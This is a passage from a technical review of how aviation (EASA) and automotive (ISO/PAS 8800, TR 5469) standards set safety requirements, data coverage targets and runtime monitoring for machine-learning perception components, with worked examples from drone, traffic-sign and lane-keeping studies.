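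Under EASA's scheme, developers start with a concept of operations, which sets out who will use the system, what they will use it for, and how people and the system divide the work. In the DLR example, the network marks people in the camera image, and the pilot decides whether to land.

The developers then state the conditions in which the whole system has to work, and break its job down into functions until they know which ones the learned component will perform. Only then do they define the component's own operating domain. EASA reserves the term "operational design domain" for this second, more detailed description, whereas carmakers use it for the whole system. Torens and colleagues chose these limits, based on the available training data and engineering judgement:

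| Condition | Whole aircraft | Person detector |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° |

The aircraft may fly at 80 metres, but the detector is not meant to work there, so the pilot or another part of the system has to handle flight at that altitude. EASA's definition of the component's domain also includes the "range and distribution" of each condition. Developers therefore have to state how often each altitude or type of weather occurs, which makes the operational profile part of the domain.

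The developers next set the component's requirements, including those for safety, security, domain monitoring and data recording. They use the operational design domain (ODD) to decide what data to collect, then label the data and divide them into separate sets for training, validation and testing. To show that the test data are good enough, EASA proposes "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set", to the "necessary level of completeness and representativeness". Data are complete if they leave out no part of the domain, and representative if they match the distribution of conditions in use.

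After training, developers have to provide "quantifiable generalization bounds", which limit how much worse the component can perform on new inputs than on the data used to measure its performance. Pai used such a bound to calculate the number of test images for the airport sign detector. Werner, Christensen and colleagues point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) that a bound is valid only if new inputs come from the same distribution as the data.

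Developers then move the trained network from their own computers to the smaller ones on the aircraft. They have to show that the move has not changed the network's behaviour, and someone has to verify the data and the trained model independently. The conventional development process continues around these steps. Engineers draw it as a V, going down from system requirements to parts and back up through tests. EASA adds a second V for data and training, and calls the result a W-shaped process.

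The last step continues while the system is in use. Developers have to build in the ability to "monitor that its inputs are within the specified operational boundaries", in both range and distribution. A monitor can check the range one input at a time, but it can detect a change in distribution, such as the hard winter in the airport example, only across many inputs.

### Writing the domain down

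EASA tells developers what a domain has to contain but not how to define one. Werner and colleagues, who also work at DLR, propose a method that starts from experts' descriptions of the system, whereas Christensen and colleagues derive the domain from records of the system's operation.

The conditions fall into three groups: fixed surroundings, such as runways; the environment, such as weather and radio links; and moving things, including other aircraft and the system itself. Each condition gets a row in a table, with its range, its unit and a note of whether the domain includes or excludes it. The developers fill in a first version from the concept of operations, refine it with the help of standards and outside experts, and check it against the original description. If they find a condition missing from the description, they have to revise both the table and the description.

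The component's domain starts as a copy of the relevant rows. Developers adjust the ranges and add a fourth group for conditions that come from other parts of the system. They also add two columns, one for the distribution of each condition and one for the sensor that measures it. If the sensor column shows that nothing on the aircraft measures fog, a monitor cannot check for fog directly, but the developers still need images of it in their data.

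Werner and colleagues tried the method on a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress its data. The method defined the domain in more detail than earlier definitions for the same use. The added detail makes the domain easier to check, but they did not test whether it leads to a safer component.

Including a condition in the tables also includes every combination of it with the other included conditions. This matters a great deal when data are thin, because a developer who enters "snow" in one row and "night" in another has promised that the component works in snow at night, perhaps without a single image of it. EASA's definition allows the range of one condition to depend on another, so the developer can write an exception, but only after noticing the gap. Unlisted conditions are assumed to have no effect, and Werner and colleagues say that developers must check this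 assumption.

### What counts as complete

Nobody has yet settled how complete the data must be. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), also from DLR, note in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* that EASA has not determined how to demonstrate the "necessary level" of completeness. They describe an earlier study by EASA and Collins Aerospace that divided the domain into subspaces and checked that each contained enough examples. That study used only two attributes, mission type and operating environment, and relied on looking at a chart to judge the result.

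Stefani and colleagues propose a stricter check. Developers divide each condition into intervals, with the width depending on how critical the condition is, and remove combinations that are physically impossible or irrelevant to safety. For example, another aircraft that is far above and only seconds away can no longer cause a collision. Every remaining combination must then contain at least one data point:

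coverage = combinations with data / combinations required = 1

Unlike the pairwise coverage that Cheng and colleagues used for road images, this requires every full combination and does not accept partial coverage. It also treats rare and common combinations alike, although developers may leave out those with a negligible probability if the certification authority agrees.

The case study was a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. Its domain has 100 intervals for relative altitude, 32 for the vertical speed of each aircraft, and 60 for the time to closest approach. These alone give about 6.1 million combinations. The researchers had 1.97 million records, enough to cover at most a third of them. Removing irrelevant combinations reduced the space to check by roughly 60%.

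An adjusted version uses a single interval, instead of 32, for the other aircraft's vertical speed. This reduces the number of combinations from 6.1 million to 192,000, but data in which the other aircraft never climbs could then count as complete. The choice of intervals therefore needs as much scrutiny as the final score.

Even full coverage is weak evidence of safety. One successful test in a cell shows, with 95% confidence, only that the component's failure rate there is below 95%. Showing a failure rate below 1% in each of 192,000 cells, at the same confidence, would take 299 successful tests per cell, or about 57 million in total. A simulator might run that many tests for a collision-avoidance system, but no one could collect that many labelled photographs of rare weather. Stefani and colleagues call coverage a prerequisite for correct behaviour, not a guarantee of it.

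EASA also commissioned research on the problem from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. *MLEAP* summarizes the two-year project, which ended in May 2024. The three organizations identified more than 15 factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative, and surveyed over 80 publications and tools. They tested the most promising methods on small practice datasets, then on larger ones, and finally on data from real aviation tasks, including transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft.

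The methods gave useful information about images and tables of numbers, but the experiments on speech yielded nothing helpful. Most of the methods had been designed for other purposes, and none directly measured completeness or representativeness. None could isolate the effect of even some of the 15 factors. Experts had to interpret every result, and the project concluded that no single method was enough. It still called the results encouraging and rejected few of the methods.

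The project recommends that developers use the operating domain to decide what data to collect before training, then use the trained model's mistakes to find what the dataset lacks. This is sensible advice for improving a dataset, but it does not give an authority a numerical threshold for accepting one. EASA's objective therefore calls for a level of completeness that its own research project could not measure directly.

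The project also reviewed theoretical generalisation bounds. Some measures based on the size of a network's weights were negatively correlated with generalisation, so a developer who relied on them might choose the worse of two networks. Bounds from independent test data avoid this problem, but they require representative data, which are hard to obtain.

### Testing and proof

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues that statistical testing alone cannot satisfy EASA's objectives, because no finite test set can certify correct behaviour across a whole input space.

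This is true if the objective is correctness for every input. But a quantitative safety target allows a small probability of failure, and a large enough representative test can support a claim that the probability is that small. Neither the sign detector nor the stop-sign recogniser could be approved if correctness for every input were required.

Engineers can check a collision-avoidance network more thoroughly than a person detector because the conventional system already has a table of the correct advice for each situation. The network only has to compress that table, so engineers can compare its output with the original. The Safety Net design combines the network with conventional data storage so that the advice remains correct. Researchers have also used Reluplex, a mathematical solver, to prove ten properties of early collision-avoidance networks. Nobody has a table of correct answers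 for all possible camera images, so engineers have to rely on tests and monitoring for a person detector.

### Twelve flights over an airfield

Torens and colleagues tested monitoring on the DLR drone in October 2022 at an airfield near Cochstedt, Germany, using mannequins in place of people. The drone made twelve flights along the same route and recorded 6,993 images. On six of the flights, the team deliberately went outside the detector's domain by flying the drone at 10, 15 or 80 metres, flying it at 15 m/s, or tilting the camera by 45°.

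The researchers labelled 587 randomly chosen images, which contained 684 mannequins. They compared the detector's results on all these images with its results on those inside the domain.

| Images | Precision (share of detections that were correct) | Recall (share of mannequins found) |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Inside the domain only | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The detector missed about half of the mannequins overall and 13% inside the domain. A monitor that hid the detector's results outside the domain would therefore remove most of the unreliable ones. It would not find the people the detector missed, and the pilot would have to look for them without help. The 13% miss rate inside the domain would also remain. That rate is per image, and a landing aircraft takes many images, but as with the airport signs, errors in successive images of the same person are unlikely to be independent.

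The size of the improvement also depends on how many flights the researchers chose to send outside the domain, and a different mix would have changed the first row of the table. The second row is more informative, although it covers only one airfield with a uniform background.

The experiment does not show that thin training data caused the errors outside the domain. A person seen from 80 metres covers a quarter as many pixels as one seen from 40 metres, the altitude of most flights inside the domain. Fast flight can also blur the image. Both problems are partly aleatoric, so more training images could not fully solve them.

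On the last flight, the researchers stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. The drone stayed within its limits on altitude, speed and camera angle, so a monitor that checked only these would have accepted the blurred images. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) explains that limits on a system's operating conditions do not always match the limits of the data a network can handle.

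A second monitor therefore measured four properties of each image. Brightness, saturation and entropy (how varied the pixel values are) barely differed between the taped flight and the others. The fourth property, the share of pixels that formed edges, was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it, so any threshold between those values would have separated the images. This is a good result for one artificial fault, but the researchers could see both groups before choosing a threshold. The result also provides little evidence about faults that leave the edges sharp, such as a coloured stain on the lens.

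The monitors were not connected to the autopilot, so the flights also did not test whether the system or a pilot would respond in time. EASA wants operators to learn of unsafe conditions early enough to act. Torens and colleagues suggest several warning levels before the aircraft leaves the domain. They also see a drawback in switching the detector off every time the aircraft leaves, because an aircraft that left often would often have no working detector.

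### How the duties grow

EASA adjusts its requirements to how much authority the system has and, as with ordinary equipment, to how a failure would affect safety. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems make decisions or act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human involvement. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) summarises the principle as assurance in proportion to the risk and to the reliance placed on the system.

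The DLR detector is a Level 1 system as long as it only informs the pilot. If it could abort a landing by itself, its level might rise, even with the same network and data.

Neither criterion measures data coverage. Two components with the same authority and the same failure effects face the same objectives, even if one has plenty of data on every condition and the other has only 200 images of snow at night. Thin data make the objectives harder to meet but do not make them stricter. The "necessary level" of completeness can be graded, and Stefani and colleagues do this by choosing narrower intervals for more critical conditions. This grades the demand for data by severity, but a thinly covered region still does not get a stricter pass mark.

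EASA deals with the remaining uncertainty mainly by restricting where learned components may be used. Assurance levels for aviation software run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where it would be minor. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept no learned components at levels A or B. The first version of ED-324/ARP6983 will also cover only C and D, because there is no agreed guidance for the higher levels. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as confirming that the 2025 proposal initially limits how critical learned components may be and bars safety-related ones from continuing to learn in service.

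The limit has a statistical advantage. Level C corresponds to major failures, which the FAA allows at a rate of up to about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. By the 3/n rule, showing this by testing would take about 300,000 representative hours without a failure, compared with three billion for catastrophic failures. The limit therefore keeps learned components out of the roles where testing could never provide enough evidence, but it also excludes some that might be safer than the equipment they would replace.

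The FAA is also starting with low-risk uses. It has agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for a small network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, a level D function. Being only one part of a larger system did not lower the network's assurance level.

### From a safety target to a pass mark

A developer who follows all these steps still has to decide what miss rate to allow the component. Pai criticises current guidance for not explaining how to derive this rate from the aircraft's safety target. Werner and colleagues similarly complain that EASA gives only "limited guidance" on turning assumptions about the whole system into evidence about the learned component. Their method carries the operating conditions over from the system to the component, but not the failure probability.

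The FAA has a different concern, that the draft of ED-324/ARP6983 pays too much attention to the development process and too little to the finished model. In meetings with industry, it has listed characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements and support with evidence, including the model's expected error, the confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. Such requirements would give authorities more numbers to examine, but applicants would still have to derive the acceptable value of each.

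EASA does not answer the criticism in its public explanations of the 2025 proposal, where it calls for measurable performance indicators, representative data and monitoring in service but gives no method for converting a target per flight hour into a miss rate per image. The draft standard leaves the conventional safety assessment largely unchanged and adds interpretations for machine learning.

EASA may reasonably leave the method open, because the airport figure depended on details of that system and a collision-avoidance system would need a different calculation. But it could still require every applicant to submit the derivation, state its assumptions and test the most important ones. An authority that checked only the final pass mark could approve a component far from its safety target, as the sign detector's independence assumption showed.

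## Road vehicles: ISO/PAS 8800 and grading by type of AI

Carmakers, like aircraft manufacturers, have to turn a safety target for the whole vehicle into a pass mark for a learned component. Their main guidance is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which covers AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a provisional document that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) can issue faster than a full standard.

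ISO/PAS 8800 builds on two older standards. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken memory chip or a programming error. Engineers grade each hazard from A to D by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how easily the driver could prevent it. ISO 21448 deals with systems that have no fault but do not perform well enough, such as a network that misses a pedestrian in snow even though its chips and code work correctly.

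Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, explain that under ISO 21448 developers try to find as many triggering conditions as possible and make the system safe in them. Triggering conditions are conditions on the road that expose a limitation of the system. For a learned component, the undiscovered ones include inputs that nobody considered when assembling the training and test data.

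PAS 8800 adapts both standards to AI. It also applies to some systems that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance but does not need to interpret data about its surroundings.

### From missed stop signs to a dataset

In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) works through an example for the British Standards Institution (BSI). The example is a learned component that finds traffic signs in a car's camera images.

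PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to the older standards. In the example, that analysis sets a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Dividing that number by the number of stop signs the car is likely to pass in that distance gives the acceptable probability of missing one sign. Engineers then consider the camera's frame rate, the number of detections the car needs before it acts, its top speed and its braking on a bad road surface. The table shows the requirements at each step.

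| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | A limited number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles |
| Component | Detect stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres, avoid false detections in 99% of frames without a sign, and locate signs to within 1.2 metres |
| Metric and threshold | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 |
| Robustness | The same threshold across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign |
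| Data | Images of every viable combination of those conditions, with further rules on cameras, sign types, labels and balance |

Hawkins gives neither the permissible number of missed signs nor the calculation that leads to 95%. The omission is serious because the same 95% of frames can result in very different rates of missed signs. Under the airport detector's rule of 6 detections in 12 images, a 5% miss rate per image would lose about one sign in two million if errors were independent, but up to one in 12 if they were clustered as badly as possible.

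Mean average precision (mAP) is meant to combine the three component requirements in one score. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold usually raises recall (the share of signs found) and reduces precision (the share of detections that are correct). Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, and mAP is its mean across sign types. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box enough.

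Developers have to show that an mAP of 0.90 satisfies the three component requirements, and in this case it does not. A detector that found the stop sign in 90% of frames and never raised a false alarm would score 0.90, but it would miss the sign in twice as many frames as the component requirement allows.

A similar problem arises with position. Developers need to show that every position error above 1.2 metres would count as a failure under mAP. Otherwise the component could pass while placing signs too far from their true positions. Hawkins instead suggests showing the converse, that any box too inaccurate for the mAP threshold would also break the 1.2-metre limit.

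The data requirement is demanding if developers take it literally. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each, while ambient light, obstruction and damage have three each, which makes 1,728 combinations. One image of each combination for each of the 43 types of sign in the dataset would take 74,304 images. The dataset has about 52,000, and the developers set a fifth of those aside for internal tests. Some combinations are not viable, so the actual requirement is lower. However, even full coverage could provide only one image per combination.

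In the example, the developers found too few images of heavy rain and added synthetic ones. They used generative AI for rain and glare and simple mathematical models for fog, then checked a random sample of the AI-generated images. They kept the pass mark at 0.90. Burton and Herd warn that synthetic data can make unknown triggering conditions more likely to stay hidden, because the artificial images may not match the real surroundings. The verification data also contain artificial images where real ones were unavailable, so a network could pass in simulated rain and still fail in real rain.

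The images come from Germany, although the car is for British roads. The developers removed signs that do not apply in Britain, but the dataset still has no images of signs used only there. British traffic also drives on the left, so many signs will appear on the opposite side of the picture. To balance the dataset, the developers merged rare wildlife warnings into one class. The merged class has enough images, but there may still be very few of any particular animal.

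Fog is the hardest condition for the car's camera, and the developers must show that the component performs at least as well in fog as a competent driver. In tests with artificial haze, the chosen network kept an mAP of 0.9 up to a haze setting of 0.5. The developers would still need to work out what visibility that setting represents on a real road.

If a component meets its requirements in only part of its input space, PAS 8800 requires developers to tell the team responsible for the whole vehicle. Hawkins suggests that team might then restrict the car to driving in fog below a certain level. In this approach the pass mark is the same everywhere, and developers exclude the regions where the component fails it.

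### What PAS 8800 leaves to the developer

PAS 8800 has many mandatory clauses. Developers must trace each AI safety requirement to a requirement on the vehicle or a possible cause of error. They must justify their choice of AI technology, analyse the dataset for gaps that could lead to a breach of a safety requirement, and specify countermeasures. Every test must have a pass criterion.

These clauses set out what developers must justify, but not what miss rate, number of images or confidence level is acceptable. ISO explains that AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk. PAS 8800 therefore offers principles for building a safety case specific to each project, so two carmakers could both follow it and set different pass marks for the same sign detector.

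ISO is at an early stage of replacing PAS 8800. In February 2026, it recorded a decision to amend or revise the document, and in March it abandoned a proposed second part, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*. On 7 October it registered two projects for full international standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts, and Part 2 will set general requirements for any AI technology. Later parts are to add detail on particular methods, such as machine learning, so any numerical guidance on training data would probably appear there. In June, ISO also began a technical report on applying PAS 8800 to automotive examples.

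### A lane detector and its safety budget

Complete derivations of a component's pass mark from a vehicle target are rare. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025), a literature survey, found little work that derives safety requirements for these components systematically. Many researchers call for traceability (a documented link from each requirement to the one it came from), but the survey found few concrete ways to achieve it.

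Practice on data is also unsettled. Researchers ask for datasets that are correct, sufficient and consistent, but usually don't say what to compare them with. Shahbeigi and Hawkins found only one framework that supplies a reference. It compares the concepts in a dataset with those in descriptions of the domain. Labels can also be unstable. In one experiment the survey describes, people who labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time.

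The York group then attempted a full derivation in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). The case is a car that keeps itself in the centre of its lane on an American highway. A network finds the lane markings, a tracker estimates the car's position between them, and a controller steers.

The car must stay within a safe area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour. It is 1.8 metres wide in a lane of 3.7 metres and travels at 31 m/s, so it has 0.95 metres to spare on each side. From this, the researchers derive two requirements for perception:

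- The estimated position may not be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 frames in a row, with a failure probability of 4.7×10⁻⁹ per hour.
- When the network finds no markings, the tracker may extrapolate from earlier ones for at most 0.94 seconds.

The second limit corresponds to 94 frames, which implies 100 frames a second. The car would therefore cover about 44 metres in 143 frames.

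An ordinary requirement might state that the detector shall report the position of lane markings whenever they are visible. Shahbeigi and colleagues consider this too vague for a learned component. Their template adds the part of the operating domain where the requirement applies, a metric with a limit, the number of inputs to measure it over, an acceptable failure probability, and a confidence level.

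They then calculate how accurate the network has to be. Because errors in successive frames are related, they assume that the error probability starts at p and grows by 5% with each frame. The chance of 143 errors in a row has to stay below 6×10⁻¹⁰. Their result follows from multiplying the probabilities:

p × 1.05p × 1.05²p × … × 1.05¹⁴²p < 6×10⁻¹⁰

This gives a p below 0.027, or an accuracy of at least 0.973. But they finally require an accuracy of only 0.889, which allows four times as many errors. They justify the lower figure by citing other safeguards in the car and the results of offline tests, but they don't calculate how much these contribute.

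The formula also wrongly lets a probability exceed 1. Starting at 0.027 and growing by 5% a frame, the probability passes 1 after about 75 frames and exceeds 27 by the last frame. If it is capped at 1, the same target allows a p of about 0.24.

However, the target's unit seems to change from the figures above it, which are per hour, to the calculation, which applies 6×10⁻¹⁰ to a single run of 143 frames. An hour of driving has 360,000 frames in which such a run could begin. Allowing for all of them reduces the limit on p to about 0.17. An accuracy of 0.889 would then meet the target, though for different reasons from those in the case study.

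That conclusion depends on the 5%, for which Shahbeigi and colleagues give no evidence. If the error probability grew by 10% a frame, the limit on p would be about 0.08 and an accuracy of 0.889 would be too low. As in the airport example, whether the pass mark is safe depends on an untested assumption about how errors cluster.

The other requirements have problems too. The network needs a recall above 0.910 and a precision above 0.995. Any network that achieves both has an accuracy of at least 0.905, so the accuracy requirement is redundant. Another requirement limits the mean squared error in position to 0.66 metres, although a squared error is measured in square metres. A mean squared error of 0.66 square metres would correspond to a typical error of 0.81 metres, more than the 0.66 metres that the perception requirement allows.

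Shahbeigi and colleagues treat gaps in the dataset separately. A network with a blind spot may fail in every frame until someone corrects it, so they argue that developers must eliminate such failures rather than assign them a probability. If validation reveals a failure that testers can reproduce, the earlier assumptions no longer hold and the safety process must restart. The accuracy figure is therefore meaningful only where the training data are adequate.

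The case study offers a structure in which requirements could vary with data coverage. The researchers divide the operating domain into partial domains, starting with one such as sunny weather and adding others, such as rain, until they have covered everything relevant. Each partial domain is linked to a set of requirements, which could be stricter where data are thin, but the researchers derive figures only for the first. They also intend the confidence level in their template to reflect imperfections in the data, but leave the method for later work.

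### Whether a number can support the claim

The flaws in the lane example illustrate an argument that Burton and Herd made two years earlier, before Burton joined the case study. They call a learned component acceptably safe if its probability of behaving correctly, over all the inputs it will meet, reaches an agreed value. Developers cannot calculate that probability because nobody fully knows how often each input occurs in traffic. Instead, they measure a failure rate on a sample, often using a property such as robustness that they believe is related to safety, and then have to argue that the measured rate is close enough to the true one.

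Burton and Herd locate the uncertainty in three parts of that argument.

The specification may be incomplete, because nobody can be certain that a list of conditions includes everything that affects the network. In the traffic-sign example, the six listed conditions leave out snow on the sign and dirt on the lens.

If the images of heavy rain are synthetic, the evidence may be weaker than it looks, because adding more images narrows the confidence interval without showing that they resemble real rain.

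Finally, the evidence may not support the claim. Burton and Herd give the example of an out-of-distribution detector. Even if experiments show that it recognises unfamiliar images, developers still have to show that such images cause a substantial share of the dangerous errors. Similarly, measuring mAP precisely does not establish that the car will miss few stop signs.

Burton and Herd conclude that a safety case needs qualitative arguments as well as numbers. They think a convincing case may be possible if developers have a good understanding of either the task and its surroundings or the system's behaviour. If both are highly uncertain, they consider a convincing case impossible with current methods. They advise starting in a restricted operating domain and relaxing the restrictions as evidence from the road accumulates.

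Numerical targets are still useful, and Burton and Herd themselves say that safety assurance for machine learning will require statistical arguments. They also acknowledge that mixed safety cases do not always make clear how much remaining risk the developers have argued for. A numerical target makes this clear. Engineers can put a miss rate of one in 5,000 into a fault tree, but not a statement that misses are "sufficiently rare".

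Publishing numbers also makes mistakes easier to find. Shahbeigi and colleagues published the 5% growth rate and the 143 frames used in their lane calculation, so anyone can check it and discover that the conclusion changes at 10%. Nobody could have discovered this if they had written only that errors were unlikely to persist. Similarly, Pai states the independence assumption behind the airport derivation openly, so testers can check it on whole approaches.

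A calculation can also include uncertainty that rests on judgement, as the stop-sign example did with its allowance for out-of-scope use. Publishing each number with its assumptions therefore answers Burton and Herd's objection better than dropping the number would.

### Grading by technology and use

ISO 26262 requires stricter development as the risk from a failure rises. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, instead grades a component by the type of AI it uses and what that AI does. It applies to all industries and covers AI that performs a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from equipment controlled by AI, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions.

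TR 5469 classifies AI by usage level and technology class. The usage level distinguishes AI that is part of a safety function from AI that engineers use only during development, and from AI that affects safety indirectly or not at all. The technology class depends on how far existing safety standards can be used to show that a component is safe. In Class I, they are sufficient. In Class II, they are not, but developers can identify other methods to fill the gaps. In Class III, no adequate set of methods is known.

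ISO accepts that some AI technology is simple enough for ISO 26262 alone to cover, which would put it in Class I. A small model whose behaviour engineers can check completely might qualify, but a deep network that detects pedestrians would not. PAS 8800 does not use the classes or levels itself, but ISO suggests that the usage levels can help developers work out their requirements.

The two scales help a project decide which methods it needs, but neither sets a pass mark or takes data coverage into account. A pedestrian detector trained on 200 images of snow at night has the same usage level as one trained on 200,000. If the task and technology are also the same, nothing in ISO's description of the classes would put the two detectors in different classes.

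The TS 22440 series will succeed TR 5469. TR 5469 describes methods and risks, whereas the first part of the new series will contain requirements, according to the German standards body DIN's project entry for *Artificial intelligence*. BSI lists the same three uses of AI and says the series will apply to every type of AI, with details specific to machine learning. The series was still in draft in 2026. The comment period for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain examples, closed on 11 April. The published scope does not mention stricter requirements where data are thin.

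The German series VDE-AR-E 2842-61, on autonomous and cognitive systems, treats uncertainty as a separate cause of failure, alongside random hardware faults and development mistakes. Errors caused by sparse training data fit this category because they come from neither broken parts nor faulty code. But this classification does not determine how much stricter requirements should be for a snowy night with 200 training images than for a sunny day with a million.

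In principle, a component's technology class could vary across its operating domain. Existing test methods might be adequate for a pedestrian detector in daylight, with 10,000 independent tests, but inadequate for the same detector on snowy nights, with 50. Developers would then assign the detector to Class II in daylight and Class III on snowy nights, and would have to collect more data or keep the car off snowy roads after dark. This would link the classes to test data, though not to training data.
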